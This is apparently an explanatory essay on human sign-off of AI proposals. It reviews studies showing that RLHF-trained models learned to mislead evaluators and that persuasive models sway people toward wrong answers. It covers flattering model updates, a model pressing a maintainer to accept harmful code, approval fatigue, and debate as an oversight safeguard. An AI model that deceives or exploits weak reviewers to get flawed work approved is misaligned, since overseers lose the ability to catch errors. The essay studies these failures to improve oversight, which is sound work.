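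The main argument that AI models will become more persuasive concerns how they are trained. The gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power, and it came from changes OpenAI made in the later stages of training. Companies could train for persuasion far more thoroughly than academics have, and they could also do so by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on people's ratings may reward a model for manipulating the raters, since an answer can score well merely by convincing them.

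Longer contact could also make models more persuasive. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of many conversations over weeks add up, and an official who works with a model every day will have hundreds of conversations. Such an official can also spend hours on a file, so reading time limits the model much less than it does in a short chat. When the adjudicator is a professional, persuasiveness therefore seems more likely to keep growing than to hit a firm ceiling, though the experiments with the public are a poor basis for estimating how fast.

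### Accuracy and the advantage of truth

More persuasive models could improve decisions if they persuaded by giving people accurate information. In the 2025 study, an automated check of 466,769 claims rated 81% as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the set-ups designed for the greatest persuasion, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

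The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. A model with more knowledge could therefore supply as many facts with fewer errors, and this may already be happening. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. That is only one model, though, and accuracy still varied widely between models in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also found that people were harder to persuade when they knew the chatbot intended to persuade them.

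Listeners in the 2026 study did not correct for persuaders' errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

Adjudicators would benefit greatly if the truth were easier to argue for than falsehood. Suppose an adjudicator who can't judge proposals unaided would approve half of the sound ones and half of the flawed ones. If a model's argument adds 1 to the log-odds of approval in every case, the adjudicator approves 73% of both. If it adds 1 for sound proposals but only 0.5 for flawed ones, the adjudicator approves 73% of the sound ones and 62% of the flawed ones. The argument then helps somewhat in telling sound proposals from flawed ones, but the adjudicator still approves more flawed proposals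 than without it. Debate, a proposed safeguard in which two models argue for opposite answers, relies on a similar advantage for the truth.

The quiz experiment shows hardly any advantage for arguing the right answer. Claude's push was 0.69 towards the right answer and 0.65 towards the wrong one, a difference well within the margin of error. DeepSeek's push was larger towards wrong answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, looked for a related advantage on moral and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept 145 questions on which every model held a steady position. The models then argued both sides before an AI judge, sometimes against each other and sometimes alone. All four were more persuasive when defending the position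 they favoured.

The models may have won more often when arguing for what they believed because the judge shared their opinions, not because they argued better. Models are trained on similar text, and the judge chose the same side of a given question about 78% to 86% of the time, whoever was arguing. If so, the result doesn't show that a model would partly give itself away by arguing worse for what it doesn't believe. The quality ratings support this explanation. When another model compared pairs of arguments without knowing which side their author favoured, it usually rated the ones against the author's own view as clearer and more relevant, and those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending an unwelcome position may take more elaborate argument, as lying does for people, but they don't test this.

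Even if sincere arguments do have an advantage, a model that wrongly believes its proposal is sound will argue for it as forcefully as if it were right. The models also often abandoned their own position when the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with it, choosing instead to defend the side the judge would prefer.

### Law professors compare answers

Very little of this evidence concerns experts making decisions in their own field. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research dealt mainly with public policy and with people in the US and Britain. Knowing about an issue seems to reduce the models' lead over human persuaders only slightly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, that lead was 7.0 points among less informed listeners and 5.4 among better informed ones. But being well informed about an issue is still far from having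 the expertise of a judge or a grant reviewer.

The closest study of experts is *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen US professors of contract law wrote short answers to 40 questions of the kind students ask after class, and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's 75% of the time, and all 16 chose AI answers more often than not. This agreement is notable because law professors often differ about quality. *SoK: Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study in which 17 law professors graded the same essays with only moderate consistency.

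Two results suggest that the AI answers were better in substance. The professors flagged 3.5% of them as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The AI advantage was also about the same for questions about what a case or statute says, where a professor can recognise a mistake, as for hypothetical cases, where several answers may be defensible. If professors had preferred the AI answers only because they were more polished, the advantage would probably have been larger for the hypothetical cases.

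Salinas and colleagues also measured features of the writing, such as length, structure, readability and confidence, and used them to predict which answer would win. The AI answers won more often than predicted, but the extra wins could still come from better writing, because the measures ignore meaning. Like the program that scored Supreme Court briefs, they don't capture whether an explanation is well organised or an example well chosen. Longer answers won more often, even though the researchers had told the models to keep to the professors' usual length of about 90 words. The harm ratings came from the same professors after reading the same prose, so they may have missed fluently written mistakes.

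Both substance and presentation probably helped, but the study can't separate them. The comparison was also easy for the models, because the professors aimed to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and were not supposed to look anything up. Even so, the best of them won about half of their comparisons with the AI systems, while the weakest won 3%.

The researchers extended the ranking to newer models, with Llama-4 Maverick, another AI model, as the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every model beat the average professor, although Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SoK* points out that AI judges tend to favour long answers, so this ranking deserves less weight than the professors' own choices.

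Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that AI beat the professors at writing explanations meant to help a student, a task in which neither had a side to argue for. The result shows that legal experts find AI writing on their own subject convincing, at least in short answers. It doesn't show how often a model could talk them into a wrong answer, as Claude did with the quiz takers.

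## How people decide on AI proposals today

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, to speed up a slow part of its website. The sign-off might go like this:

1. The agent reads the code, tries some changes and runs tests. The programmer responsible for the website sees little of this.
2. The agent writes a summary of what it changed, why the change is safe and which tests passed.
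3. The programmer, who has other work waiting, reads the summary and perhaps some of the code.
4. The programmer approves the change, asks a question or rejects it.
5. An approved change takes effect. A question brings another fluent answer, and a rejected change can come back in a new version within minutes.

Usually nobody argues against the agent's proposal, as an opposing lawyer would in court. Experimental researchers call this arrangement *consultancy*. The agent also chooses which tests to run and which results to mention. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model also chose what to investigate, but had to report every result to a judge who knew exactly how the investigation worked. The programmer may not know what the agent tried or what it left out.

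Developers can also face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts in Anthropic's programming agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At two minutes each, a hundred requests would take more than three hours. An agent can also resubmit a rejected proposal, whereas litigants usually can't retry a lost court case. If a flawed change had a 20% chance of approval each time and the agent altered only the wording, the chance of approval within three attempts would be 49%.

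Unlike a judge, the programmer asked for the work and wants it finished. But the programmer has some advantages, and can run the code, measure whether the website is faster and often undo a mistake. Sign-off should therefore work best when a proposal is easy to test, and worst when the approver has little evidence besides the proposal itself.

### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Research proposals are a good example of the second kind, because nobody knows whether an idea works until someone has tried it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers who work on language models and related technology to write one idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Then 79 experts, who didn't know where each idea came from, wrote 298 reviews, spending about 32 minutes on each.

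On average, the experts rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement (5.19 against 4.55), while the differences in feasibility and overall quality could be due to chance. Better prose probably doesn't explain the result, because a model had rewritten every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to pick out the AI ideas did no better than guessing.

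In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. New reviewers, who again didn't know the source of the idea, scored the papers and code:

| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Extra fall for AI ideas |
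| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 1.35 |

The fall measures the gap between a convincing proposal and a good one because both groups of reviewers judged the same idea, but the first had to guess whether it would work and the second could see whether it had. If the second group had simply been stricter, the human ideas should have fallen just as far, but they fell less. The last column subtracts their fall to leave the part specific to AI ideas. The researchers who carried out the ideas followed both kinds about equally closely and wrote code of equal quality, so poor execution doesn't explain the difference either.

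Some of the fall may be due to chance. The 24 AI ideas scored an average of 6.0 on paper for expected effectiveness, while the AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. If generous reviewers caused that difference, a second review would have lowered the scores by about half a point anyway, but most of the 1.9-point fall would remain. The AI ideas' final scores were lower than the human ideas', though with only 43 projects this could also be chance. It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas' lead on paper was unjustified than that they were worse.

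Many of the first reviewers assumed that the experiments would succeed and judged how interesting that would be. Their overall scores closely followed their scores for excitement (a correlation of 0.85) and hardly followed those for feasibility (0.10). Reviewers mostly noticed weak baselines, unsuitable measurements and high computing costs only once there were results to examine. Six AI ideas had also included studies with human participants or expert raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had praised such a plan as a possible major contribution. But even when Si and colleagues left those six ideas out, the scores of AI ideas still fell further than those of human ideas.

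How the agent chose its ideas probably contributed too. It generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them with a method that Si and colleagues had chosen for how well it predicted which papers a conference accepted. The human researchers mostly thought of one idea on the spot and rated it, on average, in the top 43% of their past ideas. Picking the most acceptable-looking of 200 proposals tends to find good ideas, but also ideas whose weaknesses reviewers don't notice.

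These ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only research on how to word instructions to language models, so the study is a poor guide to how good AI ideas are now. Its evidence about the reviewers should stay relevant longer, since people still have to judge most research plans before they are carried out. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed only 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the figure for papers submitted to a leading AI conference was 72%.

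### Training a model on approval

Training a model on human approval is a stronger way of aiming for approval than choosing the most appealing of many drafts. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. If raters miss the mistake in a wrong answer, the training treats that answer as if it were correct.

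Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to people's judgement. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. Another wrote short programs, which ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes to check, with the option of running their own tests. The table gives the *flawed-approval rate*, which is the share of proposals that should be rejected but that people approve:

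| What the training rewarded | Before training | After training | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments like those that had convinced earlier readers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +0.99 |
| Answers like those that chatbot users preferred | 46.7% | 70.2% | +0.99 |
| Programs that passed two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +0.78 |

After training, the models gave hardly any more correct answers. They had mainly become better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. The evaluators tried at least as hard as they had with the untrained models. Before training, the first model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which the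 faulty programs passed.

The programming result is less surprising given how the model was trained. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. The students evaluating the programs wrote only two or three simple tests for each, so the model had been trained to pass the kind of check they used. The reading experiments come closer to real training on human approval, but the evaluators were hurried and the models were tiny by today's standards.

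The researchers also trained models on whether the answer was correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. Developers can train models this way when a computer can verify the answer, as with many programs, but not when the output is a research plan or a policy recommendation. In those cases, human judgement may be the only signal available, and reviewers have the most problems to catch.

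Later work is consistent with this result but does not repeat the experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common. In answers about politics, for instance, vague qualifying words rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in people's ratings can make a model drift towards uncritical agreement. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

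These papers concern satisfaction, misleading language and flattery. They don't measure how often people approve wrong work, so the size of the effect remains unknown for current models and for experts judging work in their own field.

### Checking an answer that is usually right

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were in a hurry. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that tested whether more time and outside sources would solve the problem. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, which is roughly what anyone who signs off AI work believes.

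In the first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered on their own, questioned a 2023 model and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. If they had accepted the answers the model gave when asked directly, they would have scored 75%.

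They did show some ability to spot mistakes. Their confidence in the model's answer rose by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by only 0.80 when it was wrong. That is a clearer advantage for the truth than in the quiz experiment where Claude argued for assigned answers. But this model was not trying to win, and it often undermined its own wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people caught it in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Looking for contradictions will work less well on a model whose wrong arguments are consistent, and approval training produced such a model in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

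Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but the rise in their overall accuracy from 69% to 73% could be due to chance.

People had much better conditions in the second study. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of online research without using AI. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, while people with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%. After well over a thousand hours of research in total, neither group was more accurate than if they had approved every answer unread.

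The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, even in the second wave of the study, which offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone who expects the answer to be right may check a few of its claims, find them true and take this as support for the conclusion, though the mistake lies elsewhere. That is plausible, but the web may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. In that case, careful, unbiased people would have become more confident too.

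Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and got 73% right. The group was small and its results varied widely, with two people beating all 106 in the main study and two doing worse than nearly everyone. Still, this suggests that research alone was about as accurate as GPT-4, so it is disappointing that combining the two did not improve accuracy.

An organisation could make better use of two such opinions by keeping them separate. Suppose a person is right 73% of the time, a model is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on about six questions in ten and be right on 89% of those. The rest would need a closer look. An approver who reads the model's answer first cannot provide that independent opinion. The drawback of keeping the opinions separate is that somebody has to repeat part of the work the organisation bought the model to do.

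An earlier study, led by Samuel Bowman in 2022, was more encouraging, because people working with a model beat both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and think that, on its factual questions, many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy helps only while people know things that the model doesn't.

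### How often people approve

Anthropic has published some of the few figures on how often people approve real AI proposals. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command, but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks. Plans come less often, are easier to read and give people more to disagree with. Users may also reject a sound plan because they want something else.

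The 97% also leaves out people who no longer review each action. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips permission prompts, and nearly half of command-line users have written a standing rule that approves certain commands automatically. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, meaning that after many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

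To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a programming study. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, and the other 86% approved it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, which gave it a reason to publish figures that make human review look bad. The drop from 17% to 5% may not be all fatigue, since people who reach their fiftieth prompt may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even so, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands with hardly any argument to sway them. If 86% of dangerous requests already get through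 because people aren't reading, a more persuasive model could raise that figure only slightly. Increasing the log-odds of approval by 0.5 would bring it to about 91%.

Code review is usually a more serious check. Programmers propose a change to a shared project through a *pull request*, which somebody with authority over the project can merge or close. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of those written by people. Reviewers most often rejected agents' work for reasons to do with the project, such as the change being too large or somebody else having already made it, and less often for flaws in the code.

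Other studies give lower rates for agents, and the differences between them are large:

- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) puts the chance of acceptance between 64% and 68%, depending on the stage of the project.
- *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found an average of 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot.
- *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which covers only changes meant to make software faster, found 33% in projects that had merged few earlier requests from agents and 84% in those that had merged nearly all of them.

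The gap between 33% and 84% is about 2.4 in log-odds, far larger than any effect of better argument in courts or grant review. Some projects may give agents easier work, but much also seems to depend on a project's general attitude to agents, which corresponds to the prior leaning in the log-odds model. In the most accepting projects, 97% of merged Codex changes had no third-party review.

Review of agents' work seems to be getting more common. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from more than 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests. The 97% figure is consistent with this because it comes from one type of change in unusually accepting projects. The drop doesn't prove that people are reading more, though. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research showing that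 automated reviewers comment more often on agents' pull requests than on human ones, and that most rejected agent pull requests close without any comment on a line of code.

Human reviewers can also resist pressure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a model under test pressed a real software maintainer to accept harmful code, without success.

### Reading an approval rate

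It is tempting to conclude from a 97% approval rate that people approve everything. But a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were sound. Suppose 1,000 requests include 30 dangerous ones, and three reviewers each approve 970:

| Reviewer | Safe requests approved | Dangerous requests approved | Flawed-approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches every dangerous request | 970 | 0 | 0% |
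| Catches as many as Anthropic's testers | 944 | 26 | 86% |
| Rejects 3% of requests at random | 941 | 29 | 97% |

All three have the same approval rate, so their employer couldn't use it to tell them apart. A strict check can even raise the rate, if programmers test an agent's work more carefully before submitting it to a reviewer who catches mistakes. The rate also doesn't show corrections made before approval. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, projects merged 54.9% of the agents' accepted requests exactly as submitted, and the other 45.1% were changed first. A low rate isn't good evidence of a strong check either, because a reviewer can reject sound work and still approve flawed work.

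An organisation can measure the flawed-approval rate by planting flawed proposals, as Anthropic did. This takes little effort for dangerous commands, which an expert can recognise at once, but it tests only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant. The organisation can instead take a random sample of approved proposals and examine them much more thoroughly than the approver could. That might take an afternoon for a small change to a program, but it took about 100 hours for each of the research ideas.

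## Adding an opposing advocate or an AI reviewer

An approver could hear from a second AI model as well as the one that made the proposal. The second model might argue against the proposal, as an opposing lawyer would, or watch the conversation and warn the approver about manipulation.

In the first arrangement, which researchers call *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, where the judge hears only one model. In these experiments, that model argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

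### Why opposition might favour the truth

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a form of *scalable oversight*, a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check without help. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought of the passport, but can easily judge the point once a model raises it. Since only one model can win, each has a reason to look for whatever the other left out.

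A mathematical example shows how much work this can save the judge. Suppose a model gives a false figure for how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20). The judge can't count them all, but the model must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The model then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, or 21 if the range were twice as large, the two models disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

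Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge with limited computing time can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, by checking one model's answer. If two models debate perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which includes NP and is probably much larger.

They call this an analogy because real models don't argue perfectly and real judges make mistakes even on simple points. The honest side may also need far more computation than the dishonest one. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory let the honest debater use a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They designed forms of debate in which the honest side can win with far fewer steps, even if the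 dishonest side uses exponentially many.

Debate also needs evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever shows the coin. At sign-off, an opposing model that can read only the agent's summary has much the same problem, and would need the code and the full test results.

Experiments before 2025 had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others found that debate helped a great deal when only the debaters could read the text. The same year, Zachary Kenton and others found that when an AI judge had all the information the debaters had, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer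 alone.

### Human judges

For their own experiments, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. In each debate, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. In consultancy, it argued one side for three rounds, and the person could ask questions.

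The five experiments collected 507 judgments from people with no expertise in the subjects. Everyone chose a statement before and after hearing the arguments. The table covers the two experiments in which people judged alone and answered the same question both times:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
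| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, then 68% | 57%, then 73% |

The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = .028), but only 53 of 92 people were right afterward, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also happened to start with a lower score, which left more room for improvement.

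The direction in which people changed their minds is better evidence. Of the 23 people who switched after a debate, 19 moved to the right answer. Of the 34 who switched after consultancy, 16 did, about what we would expect if the consultant's persuasiveness had nothing to do with the truth. Consultancy still raised people's confidence more than debate did, which is a bad sign for approvers who hear only one side.

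In two more of the experiments, people read a debate and answered before they discussed it with others. Adding these people to the first group gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That gain of about 10 percentage points, or 0.4 in log-odds, is smaller than the headline result but comes from more than three times as many people.

In the first group, most of the improvement came from people who started with a mistaken belief about the whole subject, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half of them were still wrong after reading a debate in which a leading model argued for the truth. The remaining experiment tested whether a debate about one question helped people with a different question on the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be due to chance.

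After a debate, the answers people gave with more confidence were more often right. In pooled data from two of the experiments, about 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An organisation could therefore send decisions made with less confidence to a second person.

These topics were unfamiliar, so few people can have cared much about the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a topic on which people had strong opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who assessed specific factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o cited sources in its arguments, and the judges could question it.

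Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. With consultancy, the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell more, from 63.4% to 55.9%. Evidently, people with a sound general view of the science could still be misled by a persuasive argument about a detail. Both methods seemed to help sceptics, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

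Since the consultant was wrong about half the time, these averages make consultancy look worse than it would be with a model that is usually right. Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for consultants who were right and wrong, which allows a comparison closer to real sign-off:

| | One model argues for its answer | A second model argues against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers that people accepted | 84% | 70% |
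| Wrong answers that people accepted | 63% | 30% |

The second row shows how often people approved flawed proposals. Adding an opposing advocate cut that rate by about half, but it also made people reject more correct answers, because a capable opponent can make a sound proposal look doubtful.

Whether adding an opponent is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose the model makes 1,000 proposals and 900 are sound. On these figures, an opponent would stop about 33 flawed proposals and block about 125 sound ones. People would make more correct decisions overall without an opponent whenever the model is right more than about 70% of the time. So debate looks valuable for decisions that could do serious harm, but wasteful for routine changes that are easy to undo. The calculation is rough, because people who expect a model to be right would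 probably trust it more than these participants did.

### AI judges and panels

People are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI models to judge debates too. Carro and colleagues tested several, again with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (may be chance) |
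| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (may be chance) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% (may be chance) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (may be chance) |
| Gemma 3 4B, a very small model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

These judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could improve their accuracy only a little, while the debater arguing for the false statement could persuade them to abandon correct answers. Gemma, the weakest judge in the table, did no better than guessing when given both sides' arguments.

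This result fits the proposal in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. A critic that is no better at this than the judge mainly adds another persuasive argument.

Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. When they told GPT-4o to judge with a particular person's background and beliefs about COVID-19, it reached the right answer in 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for real people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Carro and colleagues also gave their AI judges beliefs but saw no such advantage. It isn't clear why the results differ, so an organisation should test an AI judge on its own kind of case before relying on it.

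A panel can be more accurate than one judge. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted the human participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. With votes weighted by confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028). The votes came from people already counted in the other results, so this isn't independent confirmation that debate works.

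Voting strengthens whichever way people already lean, so it helps only once the debate has brought most of them to the right side. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 65% of the time. That falls to about 35% if each person is right only 40% of the time.

Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the groups that talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate.

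Discussion among AI judges could make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the subject and others a false one. When panels of three copies had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to adopt the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right one 17.7% of the time.

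Panels of different models did better. The pattern reversed, with discussion raising the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference.

### When one side argues better

In all of these debates, the same model argued both sides. An organisation might instead pair a powerful agent with a cheaper critic, and the economic theory of rival advocates predicts that the better advocate will then gain an advantage. Suttle and Lillis measured how large that advantage is with AI judges when they had four AI advocates argue both sides of 15 appeals. For any two advocates, they calculate a judge's persuadability as:

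> p = |m1 − m2| / 2n

Here m1 and m2 are the numbers of contests each advocate won, and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, persuadability is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. It is 0 if they split the contests evenly and 0.5 if one advocate wins them all. Adding 0.5 to persuadability gives the stronger advocate's win rate.

Depending on the judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials.

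Since a low score can reflect either independence or an inability to tell good arguments from bad ones, Suttle and Lillis also had each judge decide the cases from the facts alone, then gave it only an argument for the opposite side. Five of the 20 judge set-ups show the range of results:

| Judge | Strongest advocate beat the weakest | Verdict changed when the two sides swapped order | Verdict changed after hearing only the opposite side |
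| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Gemini and GPT-5-nano have similar scores in the first column for opposite reasons. Gemini rarely changed its verdict, even when shown only the opposing argument. GPT-5-nano switched to the side of almost any argument shown alone, and when shown two, its verdict often depended on their order. DeepSeek was fairly consistent about which argument it favored, but it sided with the better advocate nearly every time.

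The judge's verdict also depended on how the argument was presented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of cases when it just read the opposing argument, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. They think hearing two sides largely removes the problem because there is no single user to please. An AI reviewer that rejects a proposal and then lets the agent argue back may be easier to sway than one that hears both sides together.

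The stronger advocates' success would be less worrying if it came from making better legal points. The test with the real lawyers' arguments showed that substance had some effect, and a comparison between countries also suggests this. Language models know US law better than Irish law, so an advocate with more legal knowledge should have its biggest advantage in US cases. Persuadability was higher for US cases than for Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, though the differences were statistically significant in only 13.

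The AI judges may also have responded to features that wouldn't impress a lawyer. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments. Like the AI judges, both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their rankings are a weak standard for evaluating the AI judges.

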